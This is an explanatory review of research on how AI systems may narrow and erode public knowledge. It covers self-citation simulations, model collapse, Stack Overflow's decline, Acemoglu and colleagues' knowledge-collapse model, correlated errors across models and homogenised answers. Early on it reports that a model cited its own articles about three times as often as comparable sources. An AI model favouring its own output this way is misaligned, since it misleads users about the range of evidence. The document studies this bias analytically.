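The ten answers to a comparison question counted as "collapsed" if they all named exactly the same things. Answers to a request for general advice, such as how to improve one's personal branding, counted as collapsed if another model classified every pair it compared as paraphrases. This table shows the share of questions with collapsed answers at the start and end of the first experiments, which all used a version of GPT-5.2.

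| Version | Comparisons | General advice |
|---|---|---|
| Replace All | 3% → 88% | 30% → 91% |
| Replace One | 3% → 88% | 21% → 95% |
| Search | 2% → 77% | 32% → 75% |

Collapse occurred in 79.6% of all the simulations, but not in a control run without the model's own articles. The answers also changed in content. Asked for the best video games of all time, the model named *Half-Life* in all ten of its first answers, but by the tenth round of Replace All it had stopped mentioning it.

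After one of the model's articles replaced a single source, answers to 23% of comparison questions had collapsed, compared with 29% when its articles had replaced every source. The model cited its own articles 38.9% of the time, other machine-written pages 9.4% and human-written pages 7.4%. Its articles tended to answer the question more directly, but even among sources that GPT-5.2 gave top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the model cited its own nearly three times as often as the others. Druck and Smith suspect that models favour their own writing, though they can't tell whether the style or the content is the reason.

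The simulations made collapse easier than it would be on the real web. Every new article answered exactly the question the model would be given next, and people published nothing new in the meantime. Two of the three versions also always gave the model its own article. Druck and Smith do not claim to have shown that collapse is already happening.

The experiments also left out factual questions, because responses to a question with one correct answer ought to agree. They therefore do not show that the four-hour rule would drive out correct advice, but they suggest how a machine could settle a matter of judgment for very many people, more or less by chance. The effect on the variety of people's beliefs depends on how many different systems they use.

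Filtering out machine-written pages doesn't solve the problem because detectors miss too many of them. If a detector misses 31% of machine-written articles and five on the same question are online, the chance that at least one gets through is about 85%, assuming the misses are independent.

Detectors examine wording, so even a perfect one would pass the patients' newsletter, because a person wrote every word and only the four-hour rule came from a machine. It would also pass the article in an example from Druck and Smith, in which a writer asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes her own article about the films on its list. They connect this example with what Peterson calls knowledge collapse, a narrowing of the information people reach.

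### Training on machine text

Models can also learn from machine-written text during training. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that when models are trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models, their own output becomes less varied and eventually stops resembling the human text the first model learned from. This is called model collapse.

Druck and Smith explain the mechanism with a die. If you roll a fair die ten times and weight a new die according to the results, there is about a 73% chance that at least one number never came up. The new die can never land on that number, and neither can any die based on it. Similarly, a model's output may leave out rare facts and unusual opinions by chance. Models also make errors, which the next model learns.

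The main reply is that developers can keep the human text. If half the rolls in every round came from the original fair die, a missing number would soon return. Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in 2024 that errors stay within a limit when machine text accumulates alongside the original human data instead of replacing it. Accumulation is closer to what happens on the web, where archives keep old pages. But human text from 2020 contains nothing about a drug approved in 2026, so keeping it does not help a model with new subjects if machines write most of the text about them.

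Language models improved greatly between 2022 and 2026 while machine text spread across the web. Any harm from that text must therefore have been smaller than the gains from other changes, though developers also select what the models train on. Dolezal and colleagues think the problem could affect the first stage of training, which uses web text, but probably not the later stages, which mostly use data made for the purpose. They consider it an open question whether collapse also happens when models train on the output of many different models instead of their own.

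### A model of the whole loop

Nettasinghe and Zhao combine these processes in a mathematical model of an archive, such as Wikipedia or the biomedical literature, that people and machines both write and learn from. It tracks the archive's size and quality, the skill of people, the skill of machines and the number of questions people ask machines. The equation for size is

d*K*/d*t* = α<sub>H</sub>*H* + α<sub>A</sub>*Q*·*g* − δ*K*

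Here *K* is the number of items in the archive, *H* is human skill, and *Q* is the number of questions. The two α terms set how much people and machines contribute. The gate, *g*, is the share of machine text that editors or reviewers accept. This share rises with the text's accuracy. The rate at which items disappear or go out of date is δ. Nettasinghe and Zhao ran nine scenarios.

| Scenario | Result |
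|---|---|
| Only people write | Slow growth, with rising quality |
| Machines write a little, and people learn mainly from the archive | Faster growth, with slightly lower quality |
| The same, with a stricter gate | A smaller but better archive, and more skilled machines |
| Machines write far more than people | Quality and machine skill fall, and human skill stalls |
| People learn more from machines than from the archive | Human skill and quality stagnate |
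| Both of the last two | Both kinds of skill and quality all fall, while questions soar |
| Both, in milder form, with a stricter gate | Quality levels off, and both kinds of skill improve |
| Both, with much more training on users' feedback | Machine skill rises while quality falls |
| A weak gate, heavy reliance on machines and very sensitive feedback | Repeated booms and busts |

Nettasinghe and Zhao conclude that strict gates can prevent most of the collapses. But the scenario in which a gate stops the decline also sets people's rate of contribution five times higher than in the collapse scenario and the machines' rate lower, so the improvement can't all be due to the gate.

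A deeper limitation is that the model calculates the accuracy of a machine's text by multiplying the archive's average quality by a number below 1, which represents the machine's skill. The text is therefore always worse than the archive the machine learned from, and adding it always lowers the archive's quality. This may fairly describe a chatbot that summarises web pages, but it excludes a machine that finds a new proof or corrects an old mistake. The model therefore can't be used to predict what would happen to the record if machines became better than the people who wrote it.

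### Labels and provenance records

One way to track machine text is to label it when a system produces it. The label can be a visible notice or a watermark, which is a statistical pattern in word choice that software can recognise. Dolezal and colleagues report that by April 2026 many countries had passed rules that rely on watermarks or on detecting machine text afterwards. They doubt that these rules are adequate because people can easily get round watermarks. Rewording a passage, for example, can destroy the pattern.

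The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies to mark the text their systems generate so that software can recognise it as machine-generated. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also disclose its origin, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. This exception makes sense if the reviewer catches the mistakes. If the owner of a supplement shop reads an AI-generated article, finds nothing wrong and takes responsibility for publishing it, readers may never learn that a machine wrote it.

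Dolezal and colleagues prefer to certify human work. They suggest provenance records similar to those in C2PA, a standard for attaching a signed history to a file. A publisher signs the file with a secret digital key, and readers' software can check who signed it and whether anyone has changed it since. They also want search engines and recommendation systems to favour verified human work. Certification has an advantage over watermarking because a missing record only leaves a text unverified, whereas a missing watermark can make machine text look human. But certification would disadvantage honest writers who lack the right software.

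Neither method establishes where an idea came from. A signature on the patients' group's newsletter would show that the group had published it and that nobody had altered it. To trace the four-hour rule back to the shop, a reader would also need a record linking the newsletter to the chatbot and the chatbot to the shop. The first link would exist only if the newsletter's writer had chosen to mention the chatbot.

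## How reliance on AI can reduce the knowledge that people produce

When a programmer asks a chatbot why her code crashes, only she sees the answer. If she had asked on a public forum, the question and the replies would have stayed online, where other programmers could find them and AI developers could train new models on them. So even a correct answer from a chatbot can reduce the amount of human knowledge that becomes public.

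### Stack Overflow

The best-documented case is Stack Overflow, a website where programmers have answered one another's questions since 2008. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) reported in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* that weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Weekly posts had already been falling by about 7,000 a year since 2016, so the drop equaled nearly three years of decline at that rate.

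To separate ChatGPT's effect from other causes, the researchers compared Stack Overflow with four forums they expected ChatGPT to affect less. Two were Russian and Chinese equivalents, in countries where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT. The other two were about mathematics, which early versions of ChatGPT did poorly. Six months after ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these forums. The researchers consider this a lower bound, because some people on the other forums must have used ChatGPT too. Beginners and experts cut back on posting by similar amounts, and readers' votes on the posts hardly changed, so the site was not just losing its worst material.

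Most of the decline came later. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives these figures from the site's public database:

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 (the peak year) | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

The database leaves out deleted questions. Moderators and users have had longer to delete old ones, so the true fall is probably even steeper.

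ChatGPT cannot be the only cause of Stack Overflow's decline, which had begun by about 2014, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead*. Techzine noted that many users blame hostile moderators. PPC Land mentions research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which were closed, received no response or were voted down without explanation. But users were complaining about moderators long before 2022, and the decline sped up after that year. Annual questions fell by 39% in the six years to 2022 and by 92% in the next three. The decline itself may have caused some of the later fall, because people have less reason to answer questions on a site that others are leaving.

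Easy questions have disappeared fastest. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI system to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Three years after ChatGPT's release, basic questions had fallen from about a third of the total to under 7%, and advanced ones had risen from 15% to 54%. The researchers conclude that more complex knowledge persists, but these percentages are shares of a shrinking total. The whole site received about 111,000 questions a month in 2022 and 3,314 in December 2025. If Python questions fell as fast as the rest, the number of advanced ones dropped by nearly 90%.

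Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, found that in the first year, people who had mostly answered questions posted fewer answers, while people who had mostly asked questions asked fewer and answered more. The second group's answers became more similar to ChatGPT's, and the people they replied to accepted a smaller share of them. Some of these new answers may therefore be machine text, although the site bans it.

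Programmers may also be sharing as much knowledge as before, but somewhere else. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, suggest private chats and companies' internal wikis. Reddit, a general discussion site, is a less likely destination because, according to *Beyond Code* (2025), Burtch and colleagues found that ChatGPT had no effect on the number of questions there. *Coding Alone*, a study of the code-sharing site GitHub, found that people's code output had become less closely linked to their participation in public discussion. Moving knowledge into a company wiki may do little harm to that company's programmers, but it harms everyone else, because a community cannot form common beliefs from documents that most of its members cannot read.

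### Wikipedia

Evidence that AI has reduced human contributions to Wikipedia is much weaker. PPC Land reports that human traffic to the site fell by 8% over a year, while total visits rose because of programs that copy its pages. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) found that articles resembling ChatGPT's output lost views relative to other articles after ChatGPT's launch. A general loss of interest in Wikipedia would not explain this difference, but a change in which topics people care about might.

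The same study found signs that people also edited the similar articles less, but the result was inconclusive. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024), which covered twelve language editions, found no evidence that ChatGPT affected edits or the number of editors. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar, who worked on the 2025 study, later overstated its findings by citing it as a sign that people were writing fewer articles as well as reading fewer.

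Both studies cover only the first years of chatbot use, and editors may react more slowly than readers. Chatbots are also not the only possible cause of the lost views, because Google was already showing facts from Wikipedia on its results pages, which gave people less reason to visit the site. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) found a slight fall in views of some scientific topics in late 2024 but could not determine whether language models had caused it.

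### Clicks from search pages

The effect of AI summaries in search results is clearer. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that about 18% of the Google searches it tracked produced a summary. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and in 15% of visits to pages without one. Only 1% of visits to pages with a summary led to a click on a source cited in the summary.

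That difference alone doesn't show that summaries reduce clicks, since Google might show them mostly for simple questions that need no further reading. But PPC Land describes an experiment that randomly determined which of 1,065 desktop Chrome users saw the summaries. When a summary appeared, clicks to other websites fell by 39.8%, and users were no more satisfied with the results. Simple questions therefore probably don't explain most of the difference.

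Losing readers reduces human knowledge only if it leads people to stop writing. PPC Land reports that Overfishing.org, a non-commercial reference site, closed after 21 years, and that the German media group Bauer announced it would shut a digital subsidiary with 160 jobs, naming lost clicks as one of three reasons. These cases show that losing readers can lead people to stop writing, but not how often it does.

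### Knowledge as a by-product

Acemoglu and colleagues built a mathematical model to study whether a society could lose general knowledge it already has, which we cannot tell from a fall in posts or clicks. They call the extreme outcome, in which general knowledge falls to zero, "knowledge collapse," though Peterson uses the phrase to mean something else.

In the model, people produce general knowledge partly as a by-product of solving their own problems. Suppose an engineer tracks down a rare bug to get her own system working again. Along the way she learns something about how the software behaves, which could help thousands of others if she shared it, but she would gain little from doing so. If an AI system tells her how to repair her system, she has much less reason to investigate, and the others never get what she would have learned.

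In the model, each person tries to predict two quantities. One is the same for everybody and represents general knowledge, such as how a disease works. The other is specific to each person, such as what is wrong with one patient. A prediction is right if it falls within one unit of the truth. Getting the specific quantity right has no value without also getting the general one right, just as a list of symptoms is of little use to a doctor who does not understand the disease.

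The model measures how well people know a quantity by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of their error. It uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *X*<sub>t</sub> | the stock of general knowledge: how precisely generation *t* knows the common quantity |
| *e* | the effort each person puts into learning |
| α | how steeply the cost of effort rises (effort *e* costs *e*<sup>α</sup>/α, with α above 1) |
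| σ² | how much people's specific situations vary |
| Σ² | how much the common quantity shifts between generations, as a variance |
| λ<sub>I</sub> | the precision a unit of effort adds to what a person knows about her own situation |
| λ<sub>G</sub> | the precision the same unit of effort adds to general knowledge |
| *I* | the size of the community that pools its general knowledge |
| τ<sub>A</sub> | the precision of the AI system's advice about a person's own situation |
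| Δ<sub>X</sub> | the extra value of getting both predictions right |
| G(*p*) | the chance that a prediction with precision *p* is right |
| g(*p*) | how fast that chance rises with a little more precision |

Each person increases her effort until a little more would cost as much as it gained:

Δ<sub>X</sub> · G(*X*<sub>t</sub>) · λ<sub>I</sub> · g(1/σ² + λ<sub>I</sub>*e* + τ<sub>A</sub>) = *e*<sup>α−1</sup>

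The left side of the condition is the gain from effort and the right side is the cost. General knowledge encourages effort because G(*X*<sub>t</sub>) multiplies the whole gain. AI advice discourages effort because it adds to the total precision in the brackets, which makes g smaller. λ<sub>G</sub> is missing from the condition because one person's contribution to general knowledge is too small to affect her own reward.

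The next generation's stock of general knowledge is

*X*<sub>t+1</sub> = [Σ² + (*X*<sub>t</sub> + λ<sub>G</sub>·*I*·*e*)<sup>−1</sup>]<sup>−1</sup>

The community first adds what it has learned, λ<sub>G</sub>·*I*·*e*, to the stock. Then the world changes, for example when a new disease appears, and some of the knowledge goes out of date. The equation accounts for this by converting precision into variance, adding Σ², and converting the result back. If nobody made any effort, the stock would shrink towards zero.

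AI advice affects general knowledge only by changing *e*. In the basic version of the model, AI makes no general discoveries and does not help people pool what they know.

### Why the stock can fall to zero

To keep the stock at *X*, a community has to contribute Σ²*X*²/(1 − Σ²*X*) in each generation. When *X* is small, this is roughly proportional to *X*², so a community with half as much knowledge needs about a quarter of the effort to maintain it.

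People also make less effort when they have less general knowledge, because knowing about their own situation is then less useful. For small *X*, G(*X*) is proportional to the square root of *X*, so the effort condition implies that effort is proportional to *X* raised to the power 1/[2(α − 1)].

Knowledge recovers from a very low level if that power is below 2, but not if it is above 2. When the stock halves, maintaining it takes only a quarter of the previous effort. If α is 1.5, the power is 1, so people's effort falls by only half and the stock grows again. If α is 1.2, the power is 2.5, so effort falls to about 18% of what it was and the stock keeps shrinking. The power equals 2 when α is 1.25. Below that value of α, collapse is locally stable, meaning that a community whose knowledge gets close enough to zero will lose the rest.

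The condition can also be expressed by how strongly people respond to rewards. If the reward for effort falls by 1%, effort falls by about 1/(α − 1) percent, and collapse is locally stable only if that number is above 4.

When α − 1 is above 1/4, general knowledge always settles at a single positive level, though more precise AI advice lowers that level. When α − 1 is below 1/4, there can be a tipping point. A community that starts above it settles at a high level of general knowledge, while one that starts below it ends up with none. More precise advice raises the tipping point, and beyond a critical precision, general knowledge falls to zero wherever the community starts.

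### An example with numbers

Acemoglu and colleagues do not fit their model to data. This example uses invented values that do not come from their paper: Δ<sub>X</sub> = 1, σ² = 1, λ<sub>I</sub> = 5, λ<sub>G</sub>·*I* = 100, Σ² = 0.1 and α = 1.2. The stock starts at the level where it settles without AI. Welfare is the chance of getting both predictions right minus the cost of effort.

| Precision of AI advice (τ<sub>A</sub>) | Long-run effort | Long-run stock (*X*) | Chance of getting both right | Welfare |
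|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.132 | 6.65 | 79% | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.019 | 3.53 | 80% | 0.79 |
| 1.4 | 0.002 | 1.3 | 66% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

With τ<sub>A</sub> = 1, people are better off than without AI, even though general knowledge has nearly halved. Almost all the benefit comes from the effort they save, since their predictions barely improve. With τ<sub>A</sub> = 1.4, they are worse off. The critical precision is about 1.47.

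When τ<sub>A</sub> is 2, the harm takes a long time to appear. The first generation with AI gets both predictions right 91% of the time with almost no effort, because it has inherited the knowledge of people who worked much harder. The stock of knowledge then falls to 4.0, 2.9 and 2.3 over the next three generations. The first six generations are better off than people without AI, but the seventh is worse off. A society in this position would see years of good results before its welfare showed that something was wrong.

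### Less precise advice and better pooling

Acemoglu and colleagues prove, under a technical condition on σ², that long-run welfare rises with the precision of AI advice up to a certain level and then falls. Beyond that level, the loss of general knowledge outweighs the benefit of better advice. In the example, the best level is about 0.9.

They therefore consider a regulator who makes AI advice less precise by adding random noise. If knowledge has fallen below the tipping point, the regulator first suppresses the advice completely, so that people have to learn for themselves and rebuild their shared knowledge. The regulator then allows advice again, but only up to the best level of precision. This works only if enough knowledge remains for the community to recover without AI.

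In the example, capping the advice at 0.9 raises long-run welfare from zero to 0.80. But the first generation would have had 0.91 without the cap. The economists leave this loss out because they average welfare over an unlimited future, where a few generations have no effect on the average. The regulator would have to tell sick people that better advice existed and that they could not have it. Kallel and El Louadi consider the remedy politically infeasible. The regulator would also have to know the best level of precision, which nobody has measured.

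Better pooling of human knowledge is easier to defend, because it raises long-run welfare at every level of AI precision that leaves any knowledge to pool. A larger *I* means that the same effort adds more to the common stock, which then makes further effort more worthwhile. The protection grows slowly, however. With α = 1.2, making an already very large community ten times larger raises the critical precision by only about 0.9. (A separate paper by Acemoglu, Lin and others examines aggregation in more detail.)

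Fetzer, in *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*, argues that markets make the problem worse by rewarding private predictions more than checking and sharing knowledge. He wants public institutions that reward verification. Stack Overflow used to do some of this for programmers by rewarding contributors with votes and reputation points, but it has lost most of its contributors. A new public archive would face the same competition from chatbots unless it gave people a reason to contribute other than needing an answer.

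AI might also improve pooling, for example by finding useful results published in obscure places. Acemoglu and colleagues show that this prevents the loss only if pooling improves very quickly as advice becomes more precise. With α = 1.2, the effective community would eventually have to become about 12 times larger with each additional unit of precision.

### How people respond

The model's most alarming result, a locally stable collapse, requires a 10% fall in the reward for learning to cut people's effort by more than a third. Kallel and El Louadi point out that nobody has measured this response. The decline of Stack Overflow does not show how large it is, because posting a question is only one part of learning and nobody knows how much ChatGPT reduced the reward for it.

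The effect of AI on how much people study probably differs between fields. A medical student has to pass her exams whatever a chatbot can do, but a hobbyist can stop studying whenever she likes. Acemoglu and colleagues say that professional standards, such as a minimum number of years of training, make people's effort to learn less responsive to AI. A collapse of knowledge is therefore less plausible in medicine than in fields where people learn only when they need an answer.

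The model also leaves out the possibility that people learn something else when AI takes over part of their work. An engineer who saves a day on a bug might spend it on a harder problem and publish what she finds. Kallel and El Louadi cite field research in which AI helped customer-support workers resolve problems faster, though faster work doesn't show how the workers used the time they saved. Kallel and El Louadi say the central mechanism would fail if people systematically redirected their effort towards work that adds to public knowledge.

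People who rely on AI may learn less from a task. In an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), most participants who wrote with a language model could not quote from their essays afterwards, and they did worse than others when they later wrote without help. But the experiment was small and short, and Kallel and El Louadi rightly treat it as weak evidence. It also measured what individuals remembered rather than what a community knows.

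Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model leaves out older people who pass on what they know. In the model, each generation lives for only one period, and everyone has the same motives. Robbins compares the missing people to grandmothers, who many anthropologists think helped human groups survive by providing for the young and sharing decades of experience. Such people do not teach to solve their own problems, so they have no reason to stop when an AI system can solve those problems. If they add even a small, constant amount of knowledge in each generation, the stock of knowledge cannot fall to zero.

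The objection is strong in fields that pay people to produce general knowledge. Researchers would still have reasons to run trials of a blood-pressure pill even if every patient consulted a chatbot. But a small contribution prevents only a complete collapse, and the stock of general knowledge could still fall a long way. Older experts also have to train successors, and Acemoglu and colleagues cite work by Enrique Ide on how automating entry-level jobs can stop novices from learning alongside them. If that happened, there would eventually be fewer experienced people to do what Robbins describes.

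The model may also be too pessimistic because it assumes that the precision of AI advice never changes, even when human knowledge is disappearing. Kallel and El Louadi describe the advice as becoming less reliable, because AI systems draw on that same knowledge. If they are right, a decline could partly correct itself, since people would have more reason to learn once the advice got worse. In the example, the stock of knowledge could recover if the precision fell below about 1.47 before too much knowledge was lost. But people would have to notice that the advice had got worse, and they could not tell this from a chatbot's tone.

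### If machines do the research

The basic model assumes that only people produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this by letting machines add a fixed amount, τ<sub>syn</sub>, to the common stock in each generation. They call it synthetic data, meaning data that AI systems generate without relying on human learning. The equation for the stock becomes

*X*<sub>t+1</sub> = [Σ² + (*X*<sub>t</sub> + λ<sub>G</sub>·*I*·*e* + τ<sub>syn</sub>)<sup>−1</sup>]<sup>−1</sup>

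General knowledge can then no longer fall to zero. In the numerical example, suppose τ<sub>A</sub> is 2, which would otherwise cause a collapse, and machines contribute 1 unit per generation. The stock of general knowledge settles at about 2.8, and people supply only about 6% of the knowledge added each generation. To restore the stock to its original level of 6.65, machines would have to contribute about 13 units per generation, roughly as much as people did before they had AI.

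In this model, machine discoveries slightly increase human effort, because any addition to general knowledge makes it more worthwhile for people to learn about their own situations. The personal advice discourages effort. But the same companies are likely to offer both, and in the example the advice has a much larger effect.

The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, says in its explanation of the model that public knowledge will still erode unless the machines' contribution is very strong. That is a fair summary of the equations, but they treat the contribution as a fixed number. Machines that surpassed every human researcher might add far more than people ever did. General knowledge could then grow instead of collapsing, even as the human share of new discoveries fell almost to nothing.

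How much reliance on AI can reduce the knowledge that people produce depends partly on whether machines can check their results without people, as they can in games, algorithms and formal proofs. In medicine, a machine could analyze every published trial of an existing pill and find a pattern that doctors had missed, but testing a new pill would still require human volunteers.

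## Whether AI answers make people's beliefs more alike or more divided

Even if machines add more to general knowledge than people lose, a community could still suffer if its members learn the same mistakes from them. AI answers could make people's beliefs more alike, because many people consult a few similar systems, or more divided, because a system can adapt its answer to whoever is asking. Researchers have measured how similar the systems' answers are, but they have mostly relied on mathematical models and simulations to study how those answers affect a whole population over years.

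### How much many sources are worth

The argument for Maria deferring to a chatbot assumed that the chatbot's errors were independent of her other sources' errors. When several sources tend to make the same mistakes, their errors are correlated, and consulting more of them helps less than it seems to.

Suppose *n* people estimate the size of a crowd, and each person's error has the same variance. If the errors are independent, averaging the estimates divides the variance by *n*. If any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average is only as good as the average of this many independent estimates:

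*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With 100 people and a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, the effective number of independent people is about 2. It is still about 2 with a million people, because it can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 people count as about 9.

Human sources share errors too, as when twenty newspapers print the same mistaken agency report. AI systems make this problem worse only if they make errors more correlated. A hundred people who ask a hundred different doctors get partly independent opinions, but if they all ask the same chatbot, they may all get the same opinion.

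### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Using several companies' models would help if the models failed on different questions or in different ways. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using multiple-choice questions from two public rankings of AI models. In the ranking with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. In the other ranking, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

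Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models, so models would agree on them more often than if they guessed at random. An error in the answer key would also make good models appear to share a mistake. But neither explanation easily accounts for all the differences between pairs of models. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than other models did, and one pair with no publicly stated connection, a model from Google and one from the company Writer, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

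More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This could be partly because good models get the easy questions right, so most of the questions they still miss have a tempting wrong answer. If the pattern continues, better machines will make fewer mistakes, but asking a second machine will be less likely to reveal them.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors weaken a majority vote. When models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. For comparison, if 15 models were each right on only 75% of yes-or-no questions but made independent errors, their majority would be right about 98% of the time.

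### How similar the answers are

Most questions that people ask have more than one acceptable answer, so similarity matters even when no answer is wrong. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests, repeating each request 50 times per model. They measured similarity by converting each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, with 1 as the highest score. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from Alibaba wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

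These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar different answers to the same question normally are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request. But the pairs in the original research exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity.

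The critics also repeated the best-known example, in which models write a metaphor about time. They rejected the original description of the answers as two clusters, because their 15 newer models also produced many rarer metaphors. Still, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. Time drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 subjects they tried, and they could increase variety just by changing the instructions. Neither team asked people to write metaphors, so perhaps most people would choose a river too. Wenger and Kenett, whose research Kim and colleagues cite, did compare models with people on creative tasks, and found that models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did.

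Models also narrow the range of factual answers, which bear more directly on belief than metaphors do. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, found that leading models often give a small, standard set of answers when many are valid. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) counted the different claims that models made about 155 topics. The variety had generally increased over time, but every system still produced less variety than a basic web search.

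### What gets left out

A fall in variety could be harmless if the models dropped only bad answers. To find out what disappears, *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) compared the solutions to climate change that eight models gave before and after post-training, the further training in which developers shape how a model responds.

After post-training, models mentioned renewable energy much more often and mentioned social and political change or alternative economic systems much less often. When asked about poverty, they similarly mentioned universal basic income and retraining more often, and reforms of pensions and landlords' practices less often.

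The paper reports that renewable energy became almost 50 times more likely to appear, but this figure compares odds rather than probabilities. If a model had mentioned renewables in 20% of its answers before, multiplying the odds by 45 would raise the share to about 92%, less than five times as high.

Many of the prompts asked for the "best" or "most promising" solution in a single sentence, which leaves no room for most proposals. Agreement on renewable energy might also reflect good judgment. The larger concern is that people who read such answers may not learn that other proposals exist. A model trained specially on climate questions kept more of the range of proposals, and asking general models to brainstorm first helped only a little.

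### Several models instead of one

If specialised models preserve more variety, a community might do better with many models than with one. Hodel and West (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, using small language models that learn from one another's output. They divided the same Wikipedia text among one, two, four or 16 copies of a model. Each copy trained on its share and wrote new text. The researchers then pooled and shuffled that text, divided it again, and repeated the process for ten rounds.

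A single model did best at first because it learned from all the original text, but it got worse quickly as it retrained on its own output. A group of 16 models started badly, since each had seen only a sixteenth of the text, and then improved. Over all ten rounds, four models had the best average score. With larger models and more text, 16 did best. Replacing a tenth of the machine text with original text in each round reduced the differences but did not remove the advantage of having several models.

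The score measured how well a model predicted real Wikipedia text, not whether its claims were true. The models were also thousands of times smaller than current ones, and they differed because the researchers trained them on different text. Large commercial models learn from much the same web pages, so four from different companies would probably vary less than the four in the experiment.

### When an AI system learns from the people it informs

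In that experiment, models learned only from models. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also includes people. It extends a mathematical model by the statistician Morris DeGroot, in which people repeatedly average their own belief with those of the people they listen to. The paper adds an AI system that learns from everyone's beliefs and gives everyone its answer, which then affects the beliefs it learns from next.

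Each person starts with one piece of evidence about an unknown number. After that, person *i*'s belief, *p*<sub>i</sub>, changes by this rule:

*p*<sub>i</sub>(*t*+1) = (1 − β<sub>i</sub>) · Σ<sub>j</sub> *T*<sub>ij</sub> *p*<sub>j</sub>(*t*) + β<sub>i</sub> *a*(*t*)

Here *T*<sub>ij</sub> is the weight that person *i* gives to person *j*, *a* is the AI system's answer, and β<sub>i</sub> is how much person *i* relies on it. The answer changes by a second rule:

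*a*(*t*+1) = *s* · *a*(*t*) + (1 − *s*) · Σ<sub>i</sub> α<sub>i</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub>(*t*)

The weights α<sub>i</sub> describe how strongly each person's beliefs figure in the training data. The number *s* is the share of its old answer that the system keeps, so a low *s* means fast updating. (The paper calls this number ρ, but it is not a correlation.)

As long as everyone is connected to everyone else, at least indirectly, and relies on the AI system to some extent, all the beliefs end up at the same value:

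*p*\*\* = (α + *zT*) *p*(0) / (1 + the sum of *z*), where *z* = (1 − *s*) α [*I* − (*I* − *B*)*T*]<sup>−1</sup>

In this formula, *I* is the identity matrix and *B* is a matrix with the β values on its diagonal. The final belief is a weighted average of people's initial beliefs. The best possible result weights everyone's evidence equally, since it is all equally good. The economists call the distance between the final belief and that result the learning gap.

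### An example with three people

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara estimate how many people attended a march. Ann says 4,000, Ben 5,000 and Cara 9,000, so the best available estimate is the average, 6,000. Ann gives half her weight to her own estimate and half to Ben's. Ben gives half to Ann's, a quarter to his own and a quarter to Cara's. Cara gives half to her own and half to Ben's.

Without an AI system, Ann, Ben and Cara eventually agree on 5,400. Cara's evidence gets only 20% of the influence because Ann never listens to her and Ben listens only a little. If all three give half their weight to an AI system, the result depends on whose beliefs the system learns from and how fast it updates.

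| The AI system learns from | Fast updating (*s* = 0.1) | Slow updating (*s* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| all three equally | 5,730 | 5,930 |
| only Ann and Ben | 4,900 | 4,600 |
| only Cara | 7,380 | 8,580 |

Training the AI system equally on all three people helps whether updating is fast or slow, and slow updating brings them closest to 6,000. If the training data leave someone out, the shared estimate is worse than it would be with no AI system, and slow updating makes it worse than fast updating does.

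This pattern follows from the formula. As *s* approaches 1, *z* approaches zero, and the final belief becomes the average of people's original beliefs, weighted as the developers chose in training, regardless of who listens to whom. A developer who chooses fair weights will therefore get a good result in any community. With fast updating, the system keeps learning from beliefs that conversation and its own earlier answers have distorted, so the right weights depend on the social network, which the developer cannot see.

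### Updating speed and the size of the audience

The paper's main theorem states this precisely for a community with a majority and a minority, whose members mostly talk to people in their own group. Below a threshold value of *s*, essentially no training weights would improve on having no AI system across a range of communities with different degrees of segregation and reliance on AI, while above it a range of weights would. Slow updating is still not better in every case, as the three-person example shows.

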